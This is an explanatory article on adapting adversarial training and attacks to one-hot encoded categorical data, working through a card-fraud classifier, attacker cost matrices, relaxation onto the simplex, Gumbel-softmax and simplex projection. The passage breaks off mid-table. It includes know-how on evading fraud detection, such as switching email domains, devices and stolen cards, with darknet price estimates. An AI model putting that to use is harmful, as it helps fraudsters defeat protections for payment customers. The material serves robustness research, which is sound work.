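# Adapting continuous-input defences to one-hot encoded categorical data, and testing whether they work

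## Categorical inputs, one-hot vectors and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Research on adversarial examples developed around images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Most defences assume that an input can change slightly in any direction. Categorical features, which take one value from a finite list, cannot change this way. For example, a payment card is a Visa or a Mastercard, with nothing in between, and a position in a DNA sequence holds one of four bases. A defence designed for pixels must be adapted before it can run on such features, and the adapted version must be tested separately to see whether it still protects the model.

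### A fraud classifier

Fraud detection is a good running example. The IEEE-CIS dataset, provided by Vesta Corporation for a public competition in 2019, holds around 600,000 financial transactions, and the task is to predict which are fraudulent. The fraud is of the "card not present" type, as in online purchases. Grover, Li and colleagues, who included the dataset in a benchmark for fraud detection, list product, card, address, email domain, device and date among its variables, alongside many numeric columns whose meanings are not public.

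In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) worked out what a fraudster could plausibly change in such a record. The fraudster can change the email domain by buying or registering another address, and the card type by buying another stolen card. The device type is easy to fake, since the fraudster controls the device or can run an emulator. Each change has a cost, and the fraudster profits only if the model classifies a fraudulent transaction as benign.

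### One-hot vectors and embeddings

A neural network works on numbers, so each categorical value needs a numerical code. Plain integers are a poor choice. In *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, Guo and Berkhahn (2016) give the example of coding red, blue and yellow as 1, 2 and 3, which would make blue the average of red and yellow. A one-hot vector avoids this. It has one entry per possible value of the feature, with 1 for the value taken and 0 for the others. If the card brands are ordered Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover, then Mastercard becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Email domain and device type get their own vectors, and the network receives all three joined end to end. With, say, 60 email domains and two device types, the input has 66 entries, exactly three of which are 1.

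Many networks shrink this long vector first. An embedding layer gives each value a short list of learned numbers; Guo and Berkhahn, who were predicting daily sales for a chain of 1,115 shops, gave each shop ten. The layer looks like a lookup table, but one can write it as a matrix $Q$, with one column per value, multiplied by the one-hot vector $\bar{x}$. The single 1 picks out its column:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 1.0 & -0.5 & 0.3\\ 0.7 & -0.4 & 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.0\\-0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

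Unlike a lookup table, matrix multiplication works for any four numbers. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) gives (0.6, 0.15), halfway between the Visa and Mastercard columns, and the later layers turn this into a fraud score as usual. No transaction corresponds to such an input, and ordinary training never includes one, so its score is a by-product of fitting the model to real transactions.

This also applies to other encodings. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (2024) contains a theorem that, for any encoder followed by a linear layer, some linear layer on the one-hot vector gives the same output. The theorem covers only outputs, so attacks can still behave differently from one encoding to another. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, uses one-hot encoding, as do several earlier attack papers, and reports that this choice significantly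 affects the attacks' sparsity (how few entries they alter).

A valid record is an input in which every categorical feature takes exactly one value and all the other rules of the data hold, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a one-hot feature can be invalid: it has an entry other than 0 or 1, several active entries, or no active entry. Some preprocessing drops one column, which makes an all-zero vector legitimate, but the paper's tool still treats it as invalid because attack methods cannot distinguish a true zero from an omitted value.

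### Loss, margin and accuracy under attack

For each class $j$ the model computes a score $z_j$, and it predicts the class with the highest one. The loss is a number that training tries to make small. Usually it is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score,

$$m(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y} z_j(x),$$

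and a negative margin means that the model misclassifies the record.

With two classes, as in fraud detection, the cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin $m$. With three or more classes, a higher loss can accompany a higher margin. If the first class is correct, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give a correct prediction with a loss of about 1.08, whereas 0.49, 0.51 and 0 give a wrong prediction with a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximises the loss may therefore select an input that the model still classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the margin with the opposite sign and proves that an adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbations exactly when the largest reachable value is positive. It also gives a case in which maximising the usual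 loss misses the best perturbation.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test records that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget, which limits how much the attacker may change. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker with the same budget.

The attack success rate describes the same experiment from the attacker's side, but definitions differ, so rates from two papers can be compared only after checking what each one counts. A common version is the share of initially correctly classified records that the attack turns into errors. If a fraud model gets 900 of 1,000 test transactions right and an attack flips 300 of those, adversarial accuracy is 60% and the success rate is 33%. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Adversarial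 Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* that the two add up to 100% only if the attack starts exclusively from correctly classified inputs. Silva and colleagues reserve the term for targeted attacks, which succeed only when the model predicts a class that the attacker chose beforehand.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training means training on the worst inputs that an attack finds near each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a min-max problem:

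$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution, $L$ the loss, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

A norm usually defines $S$. The l1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single entry, so an l-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ allows every pixel value in an image to change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

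The standard way to attack the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here in fact an ascent, since it raises the loss). One step with an l-infinity limit is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether increasing each entry of the input would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then replaces the result with the nearest point in the allowed set. Under an l-infinity limit, this means that any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value is moved to the nearest end of its allowed range. After some number of steps, the training procedure computes the loss at the final point and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes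 the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as the single-step version, which takes less computation.

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst input by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR10) against the strongest attacks they tried. However, all this evidence comes from l-infinity balls around images, where every point is a permissible input, and it does not automatically extend to a set of isolated points such as one-hot vectors.

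The protection also depends on the attack used in training. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three types of model on peer-to-peer loan data and attacked only features that an applicant can alter. Robustness rose sharply against the attack used in training and carried over well to other gradient-based attacks, but only weakly to salt-and-pepper noise, which uses no gradients. This noise differs from a deliberate switch of card type, so the result does not measure robustness on one-hot features. However, it gives reason to doubt that a good score against PGD indicates robustness in general.

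### What goes wrong on categorical data

PGD relies on small steps, but there are no small steps between two card brands. Any change of brand moves the one-hot vector by an l2 distance of √2, however similar the brands are. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) also describes these large, fixed jumps, and notes that a change in a numeric feature can fool the model equally well at a much smaller distance.

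If the image recipe is applied unchanged to one-hot vectors, no setting of $\varepsilon$ means "at most one substitution", where a substitution is the change of one categorical feature from its value to another. With an l-infinity limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD might move the Mastercard vector (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). This is not a valid record, and turning it back into one by keeping the largest entry gives Mastercard again. The same happens for every limit below 0.5. At a limit of 1, the allowed set contains every valid combination of values, so the fraudster could replace email, device and card all at once. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023), like most earlier work on categorical attacks, therefore limits the number of changed features instead.

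One could try every combination of values instead of using gradients. This is feasible for the three fraud features, since 60 domains, two devices and four cards make 480 records. But the number of combinations grows rapidly with input length. A DNA sequence of 100 bases has about 18 billion variants that differ from it in exactly five positions. Xu and colleagues calculate that, for attacks that first pick the most influential features and then try all combinations of values on them, the computation grows as $d^{k}$, with $d$ values per feature and a budget of $k$ changes. Greedy search, which settles one feature at a time, needs far less computation but tends to find weaker adversarial examples.

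Running time becomes a problem much sooner in adversarial training, because the attack has to run again for every example in every pass over the data. The graph search that Kireev and colleagues use for testing takes between 1 and 10 seconds to find one adversarial example. At that rate, one pass over 100,000 training records would take between about 28 hours and 12 days if the searches ran one after another. PGD handles whole batches of examples at a time, which is a large part of its appeal even where its steps don't correspond to real changes in the data.

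### The usual workaround

Researchers have therefore mostly kept gradient-based methods and adapted the data to fit them. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers containing 61 attacks on tabular models, from a literature search that ended in March 2025. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks, 13 adapt image methods such as PGD, typically by adding a projection step or a penalty in the loss for breaking the rules of the data. The review leaves out papers mainly about defence, but this pattern also matters for adversarial training, which uses an attack to generate training examples. The reviewers think small changes to existing attacks may be enough in many situations, but that categorical features and complex dependencies between features often need specialised approaches.

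For defences on one-hot data the adaptation usually goes in this order:

1. Relax: let each one-hot vector take fractional values, as a rule non-negative ones that sum to 1 (the probability simplex), so that gradient steps have somewhere to go.
2. Project: after each gradient step, return to the nearest point that the relaxed set and the attacker's budget allow.
3. Train the model on the fractional inputs that this attack finds.
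4. Attack the finished model with a method whose output is always a valid record.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group as Kireev and colleagues, relaxed one-hot features so that PGD could run on them. In the 2023 version, Kireev and colleagues tightened the relaxed set, trained a neural network on the fractional inputs, and tested it with their slow graph search over real substitutions. The network therefore learns to withstand inputs that mix several card brands, although a real fraudster can only present a card of one brand.

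## Stating what the attacker may change, and converting it into a distance

Anyone who wants to train or test a defence first has to write down which valid records the attacker can reach from a given one. These records form the discrete attack set. For a record $x$ it is

$$A(x)=\{x' \text{ valid} : x'_i=x_i \text{ for every immutable feature } i,\ \ c(x,x')\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $c(x,x')$ is either the number of substitutions or their total cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Each part of the formula requires a decision about the real attacker.

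### Choosing features, substitutions and a limit

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of defences for neural networks on tabular data, sorts the restrictions on an attacker into four types: mutability (whether a feature can change at all), range, type (such as categorical or numeric) and relations between features. In its dataset from the loan company Lending Club, it treats the 19 features the company controls as immutable. In its botnet dataset, which describes network traffic, 432 of the 756 features are mutable.

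The list of mutable features also gives a minimum standard for any defence. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* reports a model for the IEEE-CIS fraud data that receives zeros in place of email domain, device type and card type. Its accuracy is 68.5%, compared with 75.5% for an ordinary model. An attack confined to those three features cannot lower that accuracy, so a defended model that scores below 68.5% is worse than one that ignores the features.

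Even a mutable feature may have values that the attacker cannot obtain. Kireev and colleagues give the example of the email domain rr.com, which is closed to new users. Other changes are possible in only one direction. In their bank-account dataset, a fraudster can increase the number of email addresses seen on a device, but presumably cannot delete the old ones from the bank's records.

The attacker's goal also affects how low adversarial accuracy can go. Kireev and colleagues attack only fraudulent records, since a fraudster profits only when fraud passes as benign. If half of the test records are benign and the model classifies 80% of those correctly, adversarial accuracy over the whole set cannot drop below 40%, even if every fraudulent record passes as benign. Simonetto and colleagues compute adversarial accuracy on the attacked class alone, so it can reach zero.

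Image research usually requires that the altered picture still belong to its original class. The 2022 cost paper drops this requirement for tabular data, on the grounds that any successful attack that is feasible and affordable is a threat, even if it changes the record's meaning.

The simplest limit is a maximum number of substitutions, $k$. In the fraud example, email domain, device and card have 480 possible combinations. The fraudster can reach 63 new ones with $k=1$, 302 with $k=2$ and all 479 with $k=3$.

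### Distances between one-hot vectors

Gradient methods need this limit as a distance. Suppose a transaction changes from Mastercard to Discover, so that its one-hot vector goes from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1). The difference has one entry of −1, one of +1, and zeros elsewhere. Its l1 norm is 2, its l2 norm is √(1+1) = √2, and its l-infinity norm is 1. A substitution in another feature affects a separate block of entries, so $k$ substitutions give $2k$ entries of size 1:

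$$\lVert \bar{x}-\bar{x}'\rVert_1=2k,\qquad \lVert \bar{x}-\bar{x}'\rVert_2=\sqrt{2k},\qquad \lVert \bar{x}-\bar{x}'\rVert_\infty=1.$$

| Substitutions $k$ | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.000 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.449 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.828 | 1 |

If all mutable features are categorical, an l2 ball with a radius below 1.414 contains no valid record except the original. The same is true of an l-infinity ball with a radius below 1, but at a radius of 1 every mutable feature may change at once. An l2 radius of $r$ allows up to $r^2/2$ substitutions, rounded down. Half the l1 distance equals the number of substitutions, $k$, so l1 is the most convenient norm for limiting $k$.

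These conversions affect how published budgets should be read. Simonetto and colleagues use an l2 limit of 0.5 by default and also try 0.25, 1 and 5. They do not state whether one-hot columns count towards the distance. If the columns count at full size, the three smaller limits rule out every substitution, while a limit of 5 allows up to 12.

The table also assumes one unscaled entry per value. A yes/no feature stored in a single 0/1 column moves by only 1 in every norm when it flips, and so does a feature that switches to or from a value whose column was dropped in preprocessing. Standardising the columns also changes the distances. If a value occurs in 1% of records, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching to that value moves the standardised column by about 10 instead of 1. This puts rare values much further away than common ones, a difference that may be unrelated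 to how hard they are to obtain.

### Costs in place of counts

A count of changes assigns the same difficulty to a new card and a faked device type. The 2022 paper objects to both counts and norms for this reason, and asks whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible". The question has no clear answer, and a fraudster has little reason to care about it. The cost of the change is easier to estimate and matters more to whether he will make it.

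For each feature $i$, Kireev and colleagues put these costs into a matrix $C_i$, whose entry $C_i^{jk}$ is the cost of changing value $j$ into value $k$. The diagonal is zero because keeping a value has no cost, and an impossible change has infinite cost. The total cost of altering a record is the sum of the costs over its features.

Their estimates for IEEE-CIS come from online shops and darknet markets. Changing the device type costs 0.10 dollars, the minimum they allow for any change. A yahoo.com address costs 0.12 dollars, whereas an earthlink.net address requires a contract with an internet provider and costs 50. A stolen Visa or Mastercard costs 20 dollars, and the less common American Express or Discover 25. With the brands in the order Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover, and one row for each old brand, the card matrix is

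$$C_{\text{card}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&20&25&25\\20&0&25&25\\20&20&0&25\\20&20&25&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cost of a change depends on its direction. Going from Visa to Discover costs 25 dollars and going back costs 20. The differences are larger in their other datasets. Switching from a paid email address to a free one costs 0.10 dollars and the reverse costs 10. For a purchase in another city, they charge 0.10 dollars per kilometre between the two cities, as a lower bound on the fare.

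To use such prices with gradients, they write the cost of a change as a weighted l1 distance,

$$c_i(x_i,x_i')=\lVert w_i\odot(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x}_i')\rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $w_i$ is the row of $C_i$ for the current value. For a Mastercard, $w=(20, 0, 25, 25)$. Switching to Discover changes the second and fourth entries by 1 each, and the cost is 0 + 25 = 25 dollars. No factor of one half is necessary, since leaving the old value has a weight of zero. The paper prints $w_i=C_i\bar{x}_i$, which selects a column of the matrix instead of a row. For symmetric matrices this makes no difference, but here the column for Mastercard is (20, 0, 20, 20), and Discover would come out 5 dollars too cheap. Anyone implementing the method with asymmetric prices should use $C_i^{\top}\bar{x}_i$.

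The 2022 paper used a cruder formula, half the l1 distance times the price of the cheapest substitution. This never overestimates a cost, so the set includes every record the attacker can afford, but it can also include records the attacker can't. With the later prices, an earthlink.net address would cost $0.12 under this formula instead of $50. The paper's experiments avoided this particular error because they priced every change of email domain at $0.20.

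Here is what the detailed prices allow at three budgets:

| Budget | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | New device type and yahoo.com address together (0.22) | Any paid email domain, any card |
| 10 dollars | The same, or the cheapest paid email domain alone (10.00) | Paid domain plus new device type (10.10), any card |
| 25 dollars | Visa or Mastercard plus device type and yahoo.com (20.22), or American Express or Discover alone (25.00), or paid domain plus device type (10.10) | Any card plus a paid domain (30.00 or more), earthlink.net (50.00) |

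Limiting the attacker to $k$ substitutions cannot reproduce these sets for any $k$. With $k=1$, the fraudster could buy an American Express card for 25 dollars but could not change his device type and email domain together for 22 cents.

Accuracy falls in steps as the attacker's budget grows, because the possible changes have discrete prices. Kireev and colleagues trained models for a range of budgets and attacked each one with the budget it was trained for. On IEEE-CIS, accuracy dropped steeply for budgets under a dollar, stayed level while nothing new became affordable, and dropped again once the attacker could afford the more expensive email domains. A result for a single budget can fall on one of these level stretches and not show that another drop is close, so it makes sense to test just below and just above the main prices.

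The budget can also vary by record. For a profit-seeking attacker, the 2022 paper sets it to $\varepsilon(x)=g(x)-\tau$, where $g(x)$ is the attacker's gain (in fraud detection, the transaction amount) and $\tau$ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. A fraudster who stands to gain 15 dollars will not pay 20 for a card, but one who stands to gain 2,000 dollars can afford every change in the table.

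This approach depends on prices that the defender can only estimate. A model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs, so a lower bound is enough, according to the 2022 paper. But low estimates enlarge the attack set, and the model has to give up useful information to withstand it. For example, domains that nobody can register any more are a good sign of an honest customer, but a model trained as if they cost 20 cents cannot rely on them. Underestimating the attacker is more dangerous. When the 2022 paper's defenders trained for a budget of 10 and the attacker had 1,000, the attacker made a high profit. Kireev and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong cost model outside the scope of their 2023 paper.

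### Records that mix numbers and categories

Most tabular records also contain numeric features. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* argues that a shared l2 budget over all columns either restricts categorical changes severely or permits disproportionately large changes elsewhere. Suppose every numeric feature runs from 0 to 1. An l2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker move the transaction amount across half its range but not change a single category. A limit of 1.5 allows one substitution, which uses 2 of the 2.25 available in squared distance and leaves room for a numeric change of 0.5. But if the attacker makes no substitution, the same limit lets him move two numeric features across their full ranges.

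The same paper ran FGSM and PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.5 for all features, rounded the discrete ones afterwards, and measured the share of the resulting records that were statistical outliers. For FGSM against a plain feed-forward network, that share was zero on the two datasets with at most one categorical feature and between 78% and 100% on the other four. This fits the argument about shared budgets, although the datasets differ in other ways, and the outlier test depends on a separate generative model of the data. The limit of 0.5 is also awkward because a 0/1 column can just reach the midpoint, so whether it flips may depend on how the code rounds ties.

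One remedy is to set separate budgets, for instance at most two substitutions and a numeric change of at most 0.1 in the l-infinity norm. Both limits are easy to understand, and neither depends on how the other columns are scaled. But separate budgets do not let the attacker trade one kind of change for the other. A fraudster who keeps his card has money left for other changes, and separate limits ignore this. The 2022 paper makes the same objection to independent limits for each feature, arguing that they cannot capture the total cost of an attack. The objection is much weaker where the attacker has no common resource such as money.

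A second remedy is to price numeric changes as well. The 2022 paper adds them to its categorical costs as

$$\sum_{j}\Big(c_{j}^{-}\,[x_j-x_j']^{+}+c_{j}^{+}\,[x_j'-x_j]^{+}\Big),$$

where $[t]^{+}$ is $t$ if positive and 0 otherwise, so that increases and decreases can have different unit prices. In its home-loan dataset, a new phone number costs 10 dollars, a temporary change to an official document such as a car's ownership costs 100, and raising the stated income costs one dollar per dollar. Kireev and colleagues, by contrast, assume for their bank-account data that a fake payslip costs about 10 dollars whatever income it shows. With a budget of 100 dollars, the first assumption allows an extra 100 dollars of income and the second allows any income at all. The common unit is convenient, but the result can depend heavily on such guesses.

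Binning, the third option, turns each numeric feature into a categorical one. Kireev and colleagues used 10 bins per numeric feature and found that using more brought no improvement. Every feature then has a cost matrix, and a rule such as "this count can only go up" can be encoded by giving every decrease an infinite cost. However, the model loses all differences within a bin, and a tiny change across a boundary counts as a full substitution. Plain one-hot distance also ignores the order of the bins, because every pair is √2 apart. A cost matrix can restore the order by assigning higher costs to moves between more distant bins.

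For fraud, where money limits the attacker and prices are available, a total cost seems the best choice. If there are no credible prices, separate budgets for categorical and numerical changes are easier to justify than an invented exchange rate between them.

### Rules that link features

A record can be within budget and still be impossible. In the phishing dataset of Simonetto and colleagues, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it, and an address that includes "http" must also include a slash. Their botnet data has 360 rules. For example, packets cannot exceed 1,500 bytes, and the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.

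Their software accepts rules written as code, such as $F_0=F_1+F_2$. It can check a record against the rule within a tolerance, or turn the violation into a penalty whose gradient an attack can follow. It can also repair the record, for example by setting $F_0$ to 3 when the values are (0, 1, 2). A repair changes the record again, so the distance and the cost have to be recalculated.

Rules between categorical features complicate the counting of substitutions. If the fraud record also lists the browser, and the current browser does not exist for the other device type, the fraudster must change both features to switch device. A limit of $k=1$ then rules out the switch, even if a single emulator setting changes both. Counting linked changes as one action would be more realistic. The 2022 paper gets around the problem by avoiding features that depend on each other and treating the modifiable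 ones as independent.

Features that the defender computes need similar care. In credit scoring, an applicant supplies some of the inputs and the lender derives others from them. The applicant cannot set a derived feature directly, but changing its source changes it too. If the attack set holds the derived feature fixed while its source changes, it includes records that the lender's system could never produce.

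Simonetto and colleagues count any output that breaks a rule as a failed attack and restore the original record, so an attack that ignores the rules can make a model look very robust. On the Lending Club data, one ordinarily trained network classified 68.3% of the records in the attacked class correctly. An attack without knowledge of the rules did not lower this accuracy, but the benchmark's own rule-aware attack, CAA, reduced it to zero. Adding a rule can only remove records from the attack set, so it can never lower accuracy against a perfect attacker. The first attack failed here because it kept producing records that the check discarded. On the phishing data, the same type of network scored 90.1% against the first attack and 10.8% against CAA. Adversarial training without synthetic data narrowed the gap there to less than three percentage points for all five network types. On the Lending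 Club data, one type still scored 65.5% against the first attack and 10.4% against CAA after the same kind of training.

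## Relaxing one-hot vectors, projecting onto the allowed set and rounding back

A gradient method searches a continuous set, called the relaxed set, in place of the discrete attack set. The relaxed set should contain every record the attacker can reach, because a defence trained on a smaller set would miss real attacks. It should contain as little else as possible, because a model may lose accuracy by learning to withstand inputs that nobody can submit. Published relaxations differ greatly in how many such inputs they include.

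### What each relaxed set contains

The loosest version comes from *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. It adds an arbitrary vector of real numbers to the one-hot vector and limits only the cost (as before, half the l1 distance times the cheapest price). Kireev and colleagues later described this set as the non-negative vectors, but the formula in the 2022 paper also permits negative entries. Suppose the cheapest other card costs 20 dollars and the budget is also 20 dollars. The attacker can then change Mastercard, (0, 1, 0, 0), to Visa, (1, 0, 0, 0), as a real fraudster could. He can also triple the Mastercard entry, giving (0, 3, 0, 0), for the same 20 dollars. Holding both cards at once, (1, 1, 0, 0), costs only 10 dollars, because a single entry changes by 1.

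A box limits every entry to between 0 and 1, as image attacks do with pixel values. This rules out (0, 3, 0, 0) but still allows two cards at once, or none. The fraud record has 66 entries, so its box has 2⁶⁶ corners (about 7 × 10¹⁹), of which only 480 are valid combinations.

Kireev and colleagues use one probability simplex per feature (non-negative entries that sum to 1). The corners of the combined set, the product of the simplices, are exactly the 480 valid combinations, and every other point is a weighted average of them. Leaving the budget aside, the sets compare as follows for a card that is currently a Mastercard:

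| Point | Meaning | Any real vector | Non-negative | Box | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | Half Visa, half Mastercard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Two brands at once | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | No card | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 3, 0, 0) | Mastercard three times over | yes | yes | no | no |
| (−0.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | Less than no Visa | yes | no | no | no |

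This difference also affects the embeddings. With the example matrix $Q$ from the introduction, the first coordinates of the four cards' embeddings lie between −0.5 and 1.0. Every point in the simplex also gives a first coordinate in that range, because its embedding is a weighted average of the four columns. The points (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) lie outside the simplex and give 1.2 and 3.0, so the later layers receive values outside the cards' range.

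The newer cost formula also relies on the simplex. It gives the current value, Mastercard, a weight of zero, so an attacker in a box could set the Mastercard entry to zero at no cost. On the simplex, any amount taken from that entry must be added to other cards' entries, where the formula counts it. A box therefore needs a different cost formula.

### Sampling from a distribution over values

Xu and colleagues' attack instead gives each feature $i$ a list of probabilities $\pi_i$, one for each value, and looks for the probabilities that maximise the average loss of records drawn from them. These probabilities also form a point on the simplex, but the attack does not maximise the loss at that point. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for Visa, 0.4 for Mastercard and 1.5 for the input halfway between them. An attack on the simplex can reach a loss of 1.5 by moving to the midpoint. A distribution that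 draws each card half of the time has an average loss of only 0.3, because every draw is a real card.

Since the features are drawn independently, the average loss is linear in the probabilities of any one feature while the others stay the same. Without a budget, some valid record therefore always attains the maximum, and fractional inputs offer no advantage. But a random draw has no useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn value as it was. Xu and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-softmax formula, which turns a draw into a smooth function of the probabilities:

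$$\tilde x_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_{ij}+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big((\log\pi_{il}+g_l)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j).$$

Each $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau>0$ is the temperature. The entries of $\tilde x_i$ are positive and sum to 1. If the probabilities $\pi_{ij}$ sum to 1 over $j$, the largest entry belongs to value $j$ with probability $\pi_{ij}$ at any temperature, so taking the largest entry samples a value from the intended distribution. The temperature determines how close $\tilde x_i$ is to one-hot.

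Take a probability of 0.45 for Visa and 0.55 for Mastercard, and suppose that the random numbers are 0.6 and 0.4. The sums $\log\pi+g$ are then −0.127 for Visa and −0.510 for Mastercard, so this draw favours Visa:

| Temperature | Visa entry | Mastercard entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

At a temperature of 10, the network's input is almost the midpoint, and the attack can again exploit the model's behaviour between real cards. At 0.1, the input is close to a Visa. Lowering the temperature further removes most of the gradient. The derivative of the Visa entry with respect to $\log\pi$ is $\tilde x(1-\tilde x)/\tau$, which is about 0.24 at a temperature of 1 but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 0.01. At very low temperatures, the gradient comes only from rare draws that are nearly tied, and each of these contributes so much that the estimate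 becomes noisy. Xu and colleagues average the gradient over several draws per step. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding changes to a record that would reverse a model's decision, also uses Gumbel-softmax for categorical features and keeps the temperature constant during the search.

A random draw can change any number of features, so the budget has to be handled separately. Xu and colleagues first require that draws exceed the budget only with a small probability. This probability is not differentiable, so they replace it with a penalty on the sum of $-\log\pi_{i,x_i}$ over all features, where $\pi_{i,x_i}$ is the probability of keeping the current value. The penalty applies once the sum exceeds a threshold $\zeta$. Because $-\log p$ is never smaller than $1-p$, keeping the sum below $\zeta$ also keeps the expected number of changes below $\zeta$, though individual draws can still exceed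 the budget. The penalty is also harsh when a switch is nearly certain. A 45% chance of switching one feature adds 0.60 to the sum, and a certain switch makes the sum infinite, even if the budget allows one substitution.

The method stores positive weights up to a large constant $C$ instead of probabilities that sum to 1. Multiplying all of a feature's weights by the same number makes no difference, since the factor cancels in the formula. After each gradient step, an implementation should clip the weights to the range from 0 to $C$, as the paper's text describes. The printed algorithm instead takes the maximum of each weight and $C$, which would raise every weight to at least $C$.

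An earlier paper, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), handles the budget and the probabilities differently. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network to attack text classifiers. One part of it ranks the positions in a text and another ranks the replacement words. During training, each replaced word is a weighted sum of word embeddings, with weights from the Gumbel-softmax formula. During an attack, the network changes only the $k$ highest-ranked positions and inserts the highest-ranked word in each, so it cannot exceed the budget. The attack is fast because it needs no new search for each text, but Yang and colleagues rate its success as medium and that of their slower greedy search as highest.

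Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, looked for input sentences that make translation systems produce extremely long outputs. Their attack changes unconstrained numbers and converts them into probabilities with a softmax, so it needs no projection. But PGD also uses projection to enforce the attacker's limit, so a method without it must limit the number of changed words another way, for example by holding most positions constant.

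This approach also needs carefully chosen starting values. Wang and colleagues start with 1 for the current word and −1 for all others. The softmax then gives the current word a probability of 0.71 if there are four possible values, but only 0.0007 if the vocabulary has 10,000 words. The current word is still the most likely, but a draw from this distribution would almost never return it.

### Projecting onto the simplex

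Methods that change the one-hot entries directly have to project the result back onto the simplex after each gradient step. If we omit Discover to keep the example short, the order is Visa, Mastercard, American Express, and the current card, a Mastercard, is (0, 1, 0). A gradient step takes this to (0.6, 0.7, 0.1). All three entries are already between 0 and 1, so clipping them to that range changes nothing, and they still sum to 1.4 rather than 1.

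The nearest point $z$ on the simplex minimises $\lVert z-v\rVert_2$, where $v$ is the point after the step. The solution subtracts the same threshold $\theta$ from every entry and replaces negative results by zero:

$$z_j=\max(v_j-\theta,\,0),\qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ such that } \sum_j z_j=1.$$

Subtracting the same amount from each is optimal because the squared distance penalises large corrections heavily, and sharing the correction equally keeps the total penalty lowest. Entries that reach zero cannot take any more of it, so the others have to take a little extra. Sorting shows which entries those are:

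1. Sort the entries from largest to smallest as $u_1, u_2, \dots$
2. For each $j$, compute $\theta_j=(u_1+\dots+u_j-1)/j$.
3. Find the last $j$ for which $u_j>\theta_j$ and use its $\theta_j$ as the threshold.

| $j$ | $u_j$ | Running sum | $\theta_j$ | $u_j>\theta_j$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.300 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.150 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.133 | no |

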